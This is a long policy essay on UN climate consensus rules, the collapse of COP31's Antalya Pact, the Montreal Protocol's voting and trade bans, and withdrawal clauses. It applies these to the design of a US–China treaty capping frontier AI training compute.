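The annual conference decides by consensus, which in UNFCCC practice means that a decision passes only if no Party present formally objects. In principle, Tuvalu therefore has as much power to block a decision as China, which is partly why poorer countries could press for lighter duties and climate money. In November 2026 this practice left COP31 in Antalya without its main political agreement. Governments are now arguing about whether to change it, as they have on and off since 1995.

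### How consensus became the default

The climate regime uses consensus because governments never agreed on any other decision rule. The convention required the first COP, held in Berlin in 1995, to adopt rules of procedure by consensus. The secretariat modelled its draft on the rules of other environmental treaties, which let members vote when talks fail.

UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Rules of Procedure* (1996) sets out the two main versions of draft rule 42, which covered voting. In the first, Parties would try to reach consensus and, as a last resort, decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Possible exceptions for new protocols and for finance were in square brackets, which negotiators use to mark wording still in dispute. The second would require consensus on everything except finance, which Parties would decide by a two-thirds vote.

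Depledge (2024), in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, traces the deadlock to oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. They expected the Berlin conference to start talks on a stronger treaty, which became the Kyoto Protocol, and they wanted to be able to stop the treaty. American lobbyists with links to fossil fuel and car companies advised them and openly passed notes to their delegates during sessions. The chair, the Argentine diplomat Raúl Estrada Oyuela, eventually barred anyone without a government badge from the floor.

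The United States and some EU members insisted on consensus for decisions about money, because recipients would always outnumber donors in a vote. The oil exporters then proposed deciding everything, including finance, by a three-quarters majority. Developing countries liked the idea, but donors could not accept it.

The COP has applied all the draft rules except rule 42 ever since, without adopting them. Adopting a voting rule would take consensus, so any state that benefits from not having one can block it.

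Parties can still vote on a few matters, such as points of order and the election of officers. In Berlin they chose Bonn as the secretariat's home by secret ballot, though Estrada insisted it was only a survey. Votes are so rare that when a chair called for a show of hands in 2013, most delegates seem to have abstained, and Depledge suspects that many did not know what to do.

### Two attempts to introduce voting

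Chen Chimutengwende, the Zimbabwean minister who presided over the second COP, spent much of 1997 looking for a compromise. In *Adoption of the Rules of Procedure* (1997), he listed eight positions that governments held and offered them two options, a three-quarters majority or a seven-eighths majority. With 171 Parties at the time, the options required 128 or 150 votes if every Party took part. Because only two-thirds of the Parties must be present for a decision, 100 votes could have been enough for a seven-eighths majority.

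The higher threshold was meant to reassure states that feared being outvoted, and Chimutengwende noticed "a certain interest" in it. But governments did not change their positions at Kyoto that December.

In 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico tried to get around the need for consensus. Parties can amend the convention by a three-quarters vote, so the two countries proposed an amendment that would add a voting rule. But an amendment binds only the states that ratify it, so some Parties would have been subject to majority decisions while others were not. The proposal never won enough support, and it has remained on the agenda without discussion since 2018.

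### When the president ignores an objection

No rule defines consensus, so the president of the conference decides whether there is one. Presidents have treated objections very differently:

| Conference | Who objected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen, 2009 | Six countries | The COP did not adopt the Copenhagen Accord |
| Cancún, 2010 | Bolivia | The president declared the Cancún Agreements adopted |
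| Doha, 2012 | Russia, with Belarus and Ukraine | The president declared Kyoto's second round of targets adopted |
| Paris, 2015 | Nicaragua asked to speak | The president declared the Paris Agreement adopted |
| Katowice, 2018 | Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States | The COP did not "welcome" a scientific report on 1.5°C of warming |
| Glasgow, 2021 | Mainly China, India and South Africa | A call to phase out coal power became a call to phase it down |

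At Cancún, Mexico's foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, said that consensus did not mean unanimity and that no single delegation had a right of veto. Chimutengwende had concluded thirteen years earlier that consensus did not mean unanimity, but nobody had acted on that view as boldly as Espinosa did.

Presidents have overruled small states more readily than large ones, so influence at the COP depends on size even though the draft rules give each state one vote. Russia is the only large state in the table that was overruled, and it retaliated. *Framework for the Future* (Kemp 2014) reports that in 2013 Russia blocked the agenda of one of the convention's two standing committees for two weeks, demanding a discussion of how the regime takes decisions. A president can ignore Bolivia without serious consequences, but ignoring a large state can set the regime's work back by months.

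### The Antalya Pact

COP31 opened on 9 November 2026 and was due to end on 20 November. Turkey's environment minister, Murat Kurum, was its president, while Australia's climate minister, Chris Bowen, led the negotiations. *The COP we need* (Goodfellow, 2026) quotes an interview in which Bowen said the job was to "steer consensus to the most ambitious outcome that consensus will allow".

Besides dozens of technical decisions, most COPs adopt a "cover decision", an overarching political text. The draft in Antalya was called the Antalya Pact. It covered electrification, the 1.5°C goal, finance for adapting to climate change, and the oceans, but did not mention fossil fuels. Governments had agreed in Dubai in 2023 to transition away from fossil fuels, and Brazil, which hosted COP30 in 2025, had since proposed a voluntary roadmap for doing so.

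A group of oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia, together with Russia, refused any wording on fossil fuels, according to European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026). They also refused to allow the word "clean" in an electrification target. The draft instead gave a large role to capturing carbon dioxide from chimneys or removing it from the air, which critics took as permission to go on burning oil, coal and gas.

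On Sunday 22 November, nearly two days late, Kurum presented the third draft to the closing session. "Nobody got everything they wanted," he told delegates, and argued that this was part of what consensus meant. Delegates objected from the floor, and Kurum declared that there was no agreement, according to Xinhua's *COP31 fails to reach consensus on Antalya Pact* (2026). COP31 was the longest COP on record and the first since Copenhagen to end without an overall agreement.

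The states that refused the pact on the floor wanted a stronger one. Ireland's climate minister, Darragh O'Brien, who spoke for the EU, said it would not endorse a text that did not even mention the main cause of climate change. Kathy Jetnil-Kijiner, the Marshall Islands' climate envoy, told delegates, "We will not compromise our future to benefit fossil fuel interests." Both statements appear in The Local's *Climate deal collapses in chaotic end to COP31* (2026), an AFP report. The UK and Panama also refused the pact. The Brussels Times' *EU rejects COP31 decision, citing failure to address science and fossil fuels* (2026) reports that the European Commission later said accepting such a result would have put the Paris Agreement at stake.

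### Who was to blame

In The Brussels Times' *COP31 has been 'held hostage by oil-producing nations,' says EU presidency* (2026), O'Brien said that oil states had taken the conference hostage. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*. They write for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries' interests, and rely heavily on unnamed negotiators.

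In their account, the EU threatened to walk out unless the text referred to the transition away from fossil fuels. Many developing countries were ready to accept the pact even though they thought it was weak on finance and did not address their complaints about the EU's border charge on carbon-heavy imports. Some also called the EU hypocritical because European countries had been turning to Africa for gas.

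The Parties did not vote, so there is no official count of how many states were on each side, and the two sides disagree about the numbers. European Parliament Research says that more than 130 Parties refused to adopt the pact. Chatterjee and Kung say the EU claimed 130 supporters for the fossil fuel roadmap, and that the claim collapsed because more than 100 developing countries did not back it. The figures measure different things, but they are hard to reconcile because there are fewer than 200 Parties. Carbon Brief, which has less of a stake in the dispute, says only that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable nations rejected the text.

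Both camps blocked an outcome they disliked, but at different stages. During the drafting, the presidency removed what the oil exporters would not accept. The EU then had to object in public to the remaining text, which made it the more visible obstacle.

### What the conference adopted anyway

Other decisions still passed, because each agenda item needs its own consensus. Parties gave a three-year extension to a programme on "just transitions" (help for workers and regions that depend on fossil fuels) and agreed to set up a related mechanism in phases. They created a platform to help the least developed countries carry out their adaptation plans, and decided that the Adaptation Fund, which had begun under Kyoto, would serve only the Paris Agreement. Stiell listed these as evidence of progress on many fronts in the negotiations. Carbon Brief described the outcomes it highlighted as fairly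 limited or procedural.

Around 80 countries also signed a voluntary target, outside the formal negotiations, for electricity to supply 35 percent of final energy use by 2035.

Most of the failures concerned cutting emissions. Parties could not agree on their programme for faster cuts or on guidance about what new NDCs should contain. Nor could they agree on the agenda item about how the UNFCCC takes decisions. Under draft rule 16, unfinished business goes automatically to the next session, so all three items will return at COP32 in Ethiopia in 2027.

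### Would a vote have saved the pact?

With 195 Parties, the number the Paris Agreement had before the United States left, a two-thirds majority is 130 votes, a three-quarters majority is 147 and a seven-eighths majority is 171.

If the European Parliament's figure is right and those Parties would also have backed a text that named fossil fuels, that text would have narrowly passed under a two-thirds rule and failed under the other two rules. If Chatterjee and Kung are right, it would have failed under all three.

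The pact without fossil fuels would have done no better under a seven-eighths rule, which lets a decision pass over at most 24 objections. The draft rules give the EU as many votes as it has member states, so its 27 votes alone could have stopped the pact. The Arab Group, with 22 members, would need only a few allies, such as Russia, to stop a text. In *To reform climate COPs, we should start with the voting rules*, Depledge proposes either a seven-eighths majority or separate majorities of developed and developing countries. Rules like these would stop one or two governments from blocking a text, but in Antalya large groups of states opposed each other.

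### The reform debate

The proposal from Papua New Guinea and Mexico was on the COP31 agenda, and the Parties set it aside again on the first day. Three days later, in talks about the decision-making process, Tuvalu asked for a working group on voting options. Monaco supported this, but the Arab Group opposed it and said consensus was the only way forward. Goodfellow takes this account from the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, whose reporters attend UN environmental talks.

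The Environmental Integrity Group, a small mixed group that includes Switzerland and Mexico, went further and wanted the COP to adopt the draft rules, including the one on voting. It proposed ministerial consultations that would lead to changes from 2028, and suggested holding a COP only every two or three years.

News.at's *Nach Scheitern will EU-Kommissar Klimagipfel-Regeln ändern* (2026) reports that after the collapse, EU climate commissioner Wopke Hoekstra said a small minority had hijacked the process. He admitted that changing the rules would be difficult. The article also reports an EU official's statement that the EU aimed to stop individual states from blocking decisions. The EU has not yet published a proposal. It would be asking other states to give up the power to block decisions, which it had used itself two days before.

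The EU is relying more on smaller coalitions of willing countries, according to Euronews' *EU pushes to overhaul UN climate summits after COP31 collapse* (2026). O'Brien told the Irish parliament on 25 November that Ireland and Tuvalu would jointly host a conference on the transition away from fossil fuels.

On 3 December Simon Stiell, the head of the UN climate secretariat, announced five changes:

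- The secretariat will help successive presidencies follow a strategy that runs over several years.
- It will advise each presidency more directly on priorities and negotiating tactics.
- It will work with governments throughout the year and warn them earlier about likely obstacles.
- It will bring governments, companies and lenders together to carry out what the COP has already agreed.
- It will collect better evidence on whether countries and companies keep their promises.

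*UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, points out that none of the reforms changes the voting rule. Stiell cannot change that rule, which belongs to the Parties, and he promised only to support them if they asked for further reform. Better preparation might prevent texts from again arriving hours before the final session, but it would not have given Saudi Arabia and the EU wording on oil that both could accept.

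### The case for consensus

Supporters of consensus argue that states carry out decisions they have accepted and resist those imposed on them. Some of the officials Kemp interviewed feared that an outvoted country would refuse to comply.

This fear has some historical support. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7 to suspend commercial whaling. Norway used its right to object and resumed its hunt in 1993, and Japan left the commission in 2019. But most other whaling countries stopped and the catch fell steeply, so the vote achieved far more than waiting for Norway and Japan to agree would have.

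Voting also does not protect against a powerful state that is willing to use threats. In April 2025 members of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, voted 63 to 16 for a charge on ships' emissions. The United States threatened supporters of the charge with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions. In October members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the final decision for a year.

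Consensus has not kept powerful states in the agreement either. The United States could object to any COP decision and helped to weaken several, but it has still left the Paris Agreement twice.

The argument from legitimacy is better. A government can defend a decision at home more easily if it had the power to refuse, and consensus gives that power to states with little other influence. The Marshall Islands, with about 40,000 people, could reject a text in Antalya that most larger countries might have accepted. Under voting rules, the most vulnerable countries would sometimes be outvoted, as would the oil exporters.

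Kemp replies that the possibility of a vote makes agreement more likely. A state that can block a decision forever has no reason to compromise, but it will settle for a concession if it might lose a vote. Kemp cites a survey in which 79 percent of international institutions took decisions by consensus in practice, but only 47 percent had written consensus into their rules. Many organisations therefore have a voting rule but seldom use it.

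### The arithmetic of 195 vetoes

Suppose each of 195 Parties is 99 percent likely to accept a text, and each makes up its mind independently. The chance that all of them accept is 0.99¹⁹⁵, or about 14 percent. A seven-eighths rule hardly notices a few stray objections:

| Chance that each Party accepts | All 195 accept | At least 171 accept |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 82% | Almost certain |
| 99% | 14% | Almost certain |
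| 95% | 0.005% | Almost certain |
| 90% | About one in a billion | 88% |

Cover decisions seldom fail, although on these figures COPs should collapse nearly every year. This is mainly because Parties do not decide independently. The EU's members take one position, and most other countries negotiate in groups. If the 195 Parties formed fifteen blocs that each acted as one, and each bloc was 99 percent likely to accept, they would all agree 86 percent of the time.

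The chance of acceptance isn't fixed either, because a president who expects an objection changes the text until the objection goes away, and a small state that finds itself alone often keeps quiet. Consensus therefore usually produces an agreement, but a weak one. Political scientists call this the law of the least ambitious programme, because the least willing participant sets the level for everyone. At Antalya, unusually, the text had become too weak for another large group to accept.

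### How the ozone treaty tightens its limits

The Montreal Protocol has a voting rule that the UNFCCC lacks. Its members can speed up the phase-out of any chemical the treaty already controls, a change known as an adjustment. They must first try for consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the change, provided that they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the industrialised ones. Six months after the UN sends formal notice, the new limit binds every member, including those that voted against it, without ratification by national parliaments.

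Adding a new chemical is harder because it takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Members agreed in September 2007 to bring forward most of the developing countries' phase-out of HCFCs, the successors to CFCs, by ten years, and the change took effect the following May. They agreed on the amendment to add hydrofluorocarbons in October 2016, but the US Senate did not approve it until September 2022.

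Kemp reports that the members have never used the vote and counts this as evidence that a voting rule helps states reach consensus. The rule may deserve less credit, because chemical companies had substitutes to sell by the time members tightened the limits, so few governments had much reason to resist. Still, the arrangement is sound. Governments consented once to limits on a chemical and to a procedure for tightening them, and after that no single government could delay a stricter date.

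The voting rule also had to change to bring in new members. The 1987 version required a two-thirds majority representing at least half of the members' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, which protected the big consumers. The separate majorities replaced that test in 1990, when the treaty needed China and India.

### Which forum for an AI limit

The UN already has universal forums on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with forty experts who will summarise the evidence each year. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and scheduled its first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel and the dialogue deal only with civilian AI.

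Unlike the COP, the General Assembly can decide by vote, but its resolutions on such matters are not binding. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against, so the panel could start work without American approval. But a cap on training passed by the same margin would have no effect on American companies, which own most of the world's AI compute.

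China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and wants to base it in Shanghai. It would be open to all countries and would emphasise helping poorer ones use AI, which could make it a good place to bargain over access and training. It would be a weaker forum for agreeing limits, because Trump opposes global rules on AI and would be unlikely to accept them from an organisation that China had founded. China would be equally reluctant to join a club of American allies that had already settled the rules.

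An agreement on limits would therefore probably have to begin between the two governments, perhaps growing out of the dialogue they set up in 2026. A small group is also more likely to agree. If each government independently has a 90 percent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them accept it is 81 percent for two governments, 48 percent for seven and 12 percent for twenty.

The next members to add would be the four main suppliers of chips and chipmaking machines. Taiwan is one of them, which is a problem because Beijing regards it as part of China and would not join it in an agreement as a fellow state. The World Trade Organization avoided this problem in 2002 by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory", and an AI agreement could do the same.

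A founding group of two or six would have less legitimacy than the UN. Countries that did not help write the limit would be asked to respect it and admit inspectors, and they could fairly compare the group to the nuclear powers' club. The universal forums could help. The Scientific Panel could assess the evidence behind the limits, and the Global Dialogue could give other governments a regular chance to question the founders. The founders should not need either body's approval for the cap, because they would then face the Antalya problem on a subject that changes even faster.

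### What a vote could decide

Majority voting would not work among the founders. In a group of six, with the United States, China and the four chip suppliers, four votes would make a two-thirds majority. The four suppliers are American partners, so Washington could hope to win every vote, and Beijing would not sign. Weighting votes by compute, as the original Montreal rule weighted them by consumption, would not work either. The United States has well over half of the world's AI compute, so if decisions needed the support of countries holding half of it, only Washington would have a veto.

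Each of the two essential states would therefore insist on a veto over the main terms. The useful question is how many later decisions can escape that veto. One possible division is:

| Decision | Who decides | If they cannot agree |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the cap or change the treaty | The United States and China together | The cap stays where it is |
| Lower the cap, within a range fixed in the treaty | The technical body | The lower cap stands unless both states reject it |
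| Decide how to count new chips, or replace an outdated test | A panel of experts, by vote | The technical body sets a temporary rule |
| Inspect a suspicious site | Any member can ask | The inspection goes ahead |
| Appoint staff and pass the budget | All members, by majority | Existing staff and funding continue |

Under the rule in the second row, a tightening passes unless both states reject it. If each state is 90 percent likely to accept, the tightening passes 99 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent under a rule that requires both to accept. If each is 50 percent likely to accept, the figures are 75 and 25 percent. The World Trade Organization has used this "reverse consensus" since 1995 for rulings on trade disputes, which stand unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them.

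In Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, by contrast, a tightening of the cap lapses after thirty days unless both powers approve it. Reversing that default would make the cap much harder to erode, but governments would be less willing to sign, since each would be trusting experts it does not control. A fixed limit on how far the technical body could move the cap would make this more tolerable. For instance, the body could be allowed to cut the cap to no less than a third of its level in any one year, which roughly matches the pace at which training methods improve.

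The number of seats on the expert panel matters. Suppose it has twelve members, four named by Washington, four by Beijing and four by the other members, and a change needs nine votes. One power's experts and those named by the other members have only eight votes together, so at least one expert from each power has to agree. Either government could still stop a change, but only if all four of its experts voted against it. This is an improvement if the experts use their own judgment, but if they take instructions, each government still has a veto.

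The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent for inspections. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within twelve hours to stop it, so the inspected state cannot block it alone. Because no member has ever requested one, the rule is untested.

The fifth row may matter as much as the others. The World Trade Organization's members appoint the judges of its appeals court by ordinary consensus. The United States refused to approve new judges, and in December 2019 the court was left with too few to hear a case. Losing states can now appeal to a court that can't hear them, so the reverse consensus protects much less. A government that wanted to stop AI inspections could likewise block the appointment of inspectors.

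### Consensus and the five tests

A single objection at a COP usually leads the Parties to drop some wording, and they can try again a year later. In an AI agreement, a similar objection could keep a cap unchanged for a year while better training methods made it less effective.

Unanimity is practical for the first agreement because only a few states are needed. But each refusal is also final, since in a group of two there is no majority to carry on without the objector, as the whaling countries did.

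Whether outsiders can measure something affects whether governments can safely leave it to a vote. A panel can settle how many H100s a new chip counts as, because both sides can run the chip and compare results. Whether a state has broken the limit is more contentious, so the treaty would need to name a neutral judge in advance and specify what evidence would be enough.

The climate conference's procedures would be too slow for a frontier AI agreement. Under the UNFCCC's draft rules, a proposed amendment must circulate six months before the session that considers it. A Party that wants a special session has up to six months to win the support of a third of the others, and the session must then take place within ninety days. A prohibited training run of 100 days could start and finish before the session opened.

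The best reason to make the cap harder to raise than to lower is that the two governments can reverse a cut that goes too far but cannot recall models trained under a cap set too high. Raising the cap should therefore require both governments' approval, and lowering it should require approval from as few people as the governments will agree to.

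## Withdrawal, staying out and trade penalties

A government that can't get a limit loosened by negotiation can leave the treaty. The Paris Agreement lets countries leave easily and without penalty, while the Montreal Protocol penalizes countries outside it by restricting their trade with members in ozone-depleting substances.

### Leaving the Paris Agreement

Under Article 28 of the Paris Agreement, a Party can give notice of withdrawal once it has been a member for three years, and its membership ends a year after the UN receives the notice. The clause appears in the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), the official notice of the latest departure. A government that leaves faces no penalty and need not give a reason. Leaving the UNFCCC also means leaving the Paris Agreement.

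Tol (2016), an economist, defends this sort of arrangement in *The Structure of the Climate Debate*, arguing that international law is too weak to make states provide a global benefit against their own interest. On this view, a voluntary treaty that half works is better than twenty years of failed attempts at binding targets. Easy exit also makes joining less risky for a hesitant government.

Only the United States has used Article 28, and it has done so twice:

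| Step | Notice | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| First exit from Paris | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 |
| Return to Paris | 20 January 2021 | 19 February 2021 |
| Second exit from Paris | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
| Exit from the UNFCCC | 27 February 2026 | due 27 February 2027 |

Trump announced the first exit in June 2017, when the agreement was seven months old, but the three-year wait kept him from giving notice until November 2019. The exit took effect the day after the 2020 election, which he lost. Joe Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office. Joining takes thirty days, so the United States was out for 107 days. The three-year wait did not delay the second exit, because by 2025 the country had been back for almost four years.

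The United States' withdrawal from the UNFCCC takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). The country was still a member in December 2026, though it sent no official delegation to COP31. No country has left the convention before, according to *Clock starts ticking for US withdrawal from climate treaty* (Schonhardt, 2026). The secretariat also stands to lose a large donor, since the United States normally pays 22 percent of its budget (Nukta, 2025).

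This exit will be harder to undo. Only members of the UNFCCC can join the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention first, and lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 consent would still cover that. *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (Volcovici, 2026) reports that American politicians who came to Antalya promised the country would return "with humility". The Democrats' gains in that month's congressional elections encouraged them, but Congress can't rejoin on a president's behalf.

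### Nobody followed

In January 2026, the United States was the only country ever to have left the Paris Agreement, according to ESG Today's *U.S. Formally Exits the Paris Agreement (Again)*. The draft texts at COP31 that November still listed 194 Parties, one fewer than before the US exit, so no other country had left by then. The only other countries outside the agreement are Iran, Libya and Yemen, which never ratified it, according to VOVWORLD's *US to withdraw from climate deal on Jan. 27, 2026, says UN*.

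A government that dislikes climate policy gains little by leaving the Paris Agreement, because it can stay, file a weak pledge and miss it. Argentina's government called its negotiators home from the 2024 climate conference but remained in the agreement. Canada, by contrast, left the Kyoto Protocol when staying would have cost it billions.

UNEP estimates that the American exit will add about 0.1°C of warming by 2100. In its 2026 report, UNEP attributed a worse projection than the year before to the exit and to revised figures for past emissions, according to ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026). American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, about 70 percent of the combined increase in the 124 countries whose emissions grew.

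The treaty exit probably caused little of this, because Trump could have promoted coal just as freely if the United States had stayed in. UNEP attributed the American increase to higher electricity demand and a revival of coal power, and the report's lead author, Anne Olhoff, tied the 0.1°C to the change in American policy.

### Montreal's ban on trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol's exit clause is hardly stricter than Article 28 of the Paris Agreement. A member can leave on a year's notice once it has been subject to the limits for four years. No member ever has, mainly because leaving would restrict its trade.

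Members of the Montreal Protocol stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also agreed to refuse products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. Outsiders therefore lost members as both suppliers of CFCs and customers for goods that used them. The import bans also kept factories from escaping the limits by moving to a non-member and selling back to members, the kind of leakage that weakened Kyoto.

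The ban did not apply to a non-member country that could show it obeyed the limits. This mattered to Taiwan, which could not join because it is not a UN member. Taiwan phased out CFCs on the industrial countries' timetable to protect its exports. South Korea, which had been expanding its CFC production and sold refrigerators and cars abroad, joined in 1992.

The Montreal Protocol grew from about thirty parties at the start of 1989 to 198, which is universal membership. The effect of its ban on trade with non-parties is hard to separate from the effects of cheap substitutes and the Multilateral Fund, which brought in China and India. Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* that once enough countries had joined, the trade ban made the rest better off joining too.

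The ten-state example shows how that could happen. A state that stays out saves a net 0.7, and without trade penalties the largest stable group has four members. Suppose each member refuses some trade with every outsider, and each refusal makes the outsider lose 0.2. Four members together impose a loss of 0.8, which is more than 0.7, so the other six join. If each refusal made the outsider lose only 0.15, four members would impose a loss of 0.6 and the group would stay at four. Raising the penalty from 0.15 to 0.2 therefore raises membership from four to ten. The example leaves out what members themselves lose by giving up the trade, which was little for CFCs.

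### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a similar penalty for carbon in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members would adopt the same minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, including goods whose production released little carbon.

Nordhaus tested the idea in a model of fifteen world regions. Each region joined only if it gained economically, counting the cost of cutting emissions, the climate damage avoided and the effects on trade. The model treated the choice as a single decision and assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, which would require a change in world trade law.

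With no tariff, the model produced no stable club that cut emissions by more than a trivial amount. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, about Nordhaus's estimate of the harm done by each tonne emitted, a tariff of roughly 2 or 3 percent brought in nearly every region. At $50, this took a tariff of around 5 percent. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff left many regions outside, because joining became more expensive while the cost of staying out stayed the same.

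The assumption about retaliation is the weak point. The United States raised its average tariff from under 3 percent to over 10 percent in 2025, for reasons unrelated to climate, and other countries retaliated or made concessions. A 3 percent climate tariff would hardly stand out among duties of that size. The US government would also probably treat it as a hostile act, as it did the proposed charge on ships' emissions.

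### The EU's border charge

The nearest real case is the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. Since January 2026, importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity have owed a charge for the carbon dioxide released in making them, and they will buy the first certificates in 2027. The price follows the EU's own carbon market, and importers can deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. Making a tonne of steel in a coal-fired blast furnace releases about two tonnes of carbon dioxide, so at €75 per tonne of carbon dioxide the full charge would be about €150. The EU is phasing in the charge until 2034 as it withdraws the free permits its own factories still receive.

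A Party to the Paris Agreement with no carbon price pays the same charge as a non-member would, so the charge doesn't penalize staying out of a treaty. It covers only a few goods. Nordhaus found charges of this type too weak to make countries join a climate club, because the carbon in a country's exports is a small part of its economy.

India, China and other developing countries object that the EU imposed the charge on its own authority and that it protects European industry. They also say it breaks the CBDR principle, since a Mozambican smelter faces the same price per tonne as a Canadian one. The EU keeps the revenue, and measuring emissions to European standards is expensive for small exporters. The last two objections are the strongest, and the EU could address both by returning some of the money to the poorer countries that pay it.

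The EU's carbon border charge seems to have changed policy elsewhere. Turkey, India and Brazil have been preparing carbon markets, and in 2025 China extended its own to steel, cement and aluminium. These governments had other reasons too, but a government that prices carbon at home keeps revenue that would otherwise go to the EU. The charge is the nearest thing to a penalty for leaving the Paris Agreement, but the United States was able to weaken it soon after announcing its departure. In an August 2025 trade deal, the EU promised the United States extra flexibility in applying the charge.

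### One exit from an AI agreement

When the United States left the Paris Agreement, its emissions policy got worse over months and years, but the other 194 Parties mostly continued with the policies they already had. The loss was small compared with what remained. In the two-state AI race, the agreement ends if either state leaves. The other state's payoff then falls from 3 to 0, unless it races too, in which case each state gets 1.

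Treaties between rivals have usually let members withdraw, even though one withdrawal can release the others from their obligations. When Japan gave notice under the Washington Naval Treaty in 1934, the treaty ended two years later for all its members. When George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002, on six months' notice, Russia declared the next day that it no longer considered itself bound by another arms treaty, START II. The Senate had approved the missile treaty by 88 votes to 2 in 1972, but Bush withdrew without asking the Senate. Ratification would therefore not stop a later president from withdrawing from an AI agreement.

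### Four months' notice

Finke recommends that states be able to leave an AI agreement on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement, until then far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts to build a data centre for them. The signatories would need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. Finke uses four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, though the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale is planned to take twelve. Only about 28 percent of the 86 international agreements in a survey Finke cites have notice periods as short as four months.

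This reasoning assumes that members cannot reliably prevent or predict an outsider's growth in computing power, and that construction does not get faster. If the agreement restricted smaller training runs, an outsider could reach the limit in a smaller building that went up faster, and four months would be too long.

Finke's notice period protects the state that wants to leave. Protecting the other members from that state requires a different calculation. This table shows how long a state, once free to act, would take to finish a training run of 10²⁷ operations, using the same figures per chip as before.

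| What the state has on that day | Construction | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million H100s, working together | none | 12 days | 12 days |
| 100,000 H100s, working together | none | 116 days | about 4 months |
| 100,000 H100s and an empty plot | 4 months | 116 days | about 8 months |
| Chips for a gigawatt site (about 700,000 H100s) and an empty plot | 12 months | 16 days | about 12½ months |

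A state that starts from the last two rows gives its rivals plenty of time. But the United States and China already have large data centres, so construction time is almost irrelevant for them. A cluster of 100,000 chips would pass Scher and colleagues' cap of 10²⁴ operations less than three hours after the notice expired. Unless the agreement also removes chips or breaks up large clusters, the notice period is the only warning the other side gets.

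Four months' notice gives a rival with its own clusters enough time to prepare a run and start it on the same day as the withdrawing state. It doesn't give the rival time to obtain many more chips, or offset a year of quiet preparation before the notice. The withdrawing state could spend that year collecting data and testing its software on permitted runs without breaking any rule. Two states that can each break out within weeks may deter one another, but the arrangement is unstable because a false rumour about one could prompt both to break out.

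A longer notice period would be safer between the two main rivals but riskier if outsiders can catch up. If frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year and methods kept improving threefold, an outsider could improve about fifteenfold during a year's notice and two and a half times during four months. Even if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, the treaty should keep a withdrawal clause, which Finke would leave out in that case. A government with no lawful way out can still leave, and it then has a reason to do so secretly. If members controlled the chip supply well enough to hold outsiders back, a year's notice would be better than four months or no withdrawal clause.

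A notice period also has to be hard to evade. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, then suspended it one day before the three-month notice period ended. When it revived the withdrawal in January 2003, a few weeks after expelling inspectors, it claimed that only one day of notice remained. An AI agreement should therefore restart the notice period whenever a state revives a suspended withdrawal, and require the state to admit inspectors until the period ends. A state that cheats gives no notice, so any warning depends on how quickly inspectors detect a forbidden run.

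### Chips as the trade lever

AI chips are a better target for a trade ban than carbon-intensive goods, because so few companies can make them. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the best ones, depends on machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds those machines. Japanese companies supply much of the other equipment and materials. If the governments of Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and the United States cooperated, a state outside the agreement could buy very few good chips.

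The United States has used this measure against China since October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Japan and the Netherlands added restrictions in 2023. The controls reduced China's access to computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

The controls have also given China a reason to end its reliance on American chips. In 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the weakened chips that Nvidia was still allowed to sell, and that October Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said its share of China's advanced AI chip market had fallen from 95 percent to zero. Zhang (2026), in *《旧金山宣言》挡不住AI开放合作的大势*, a commentary in China's official Science and Technology Daily, says an Associated Press investigation in June 2026 found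 that the controls were helping Chinese chipmakers grow. The newspaper has an interest in calling the controls futile, but a protected home market is a familiar way for an industry to grow.

Export controls have strained cooperation on AI but have not prevented it. The Chinese delegation protested against them at the 2024 Geneva talks, but China still agreed to the 2026 standing dialogue.

Even a complete embargo acts slowly, because chips a state already owns keep working for years. If world AI compute keeps growing about 3.3-fold a year and one state's stock stays the same, that state's share falls to roughly 30 percent of its former level after one year and 9 percent after two. The decline would hurt a government that was thinking ahead, but a training run of 12 or even 116 days would finish long before the decline mattered.

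### The San Francisco Declaration

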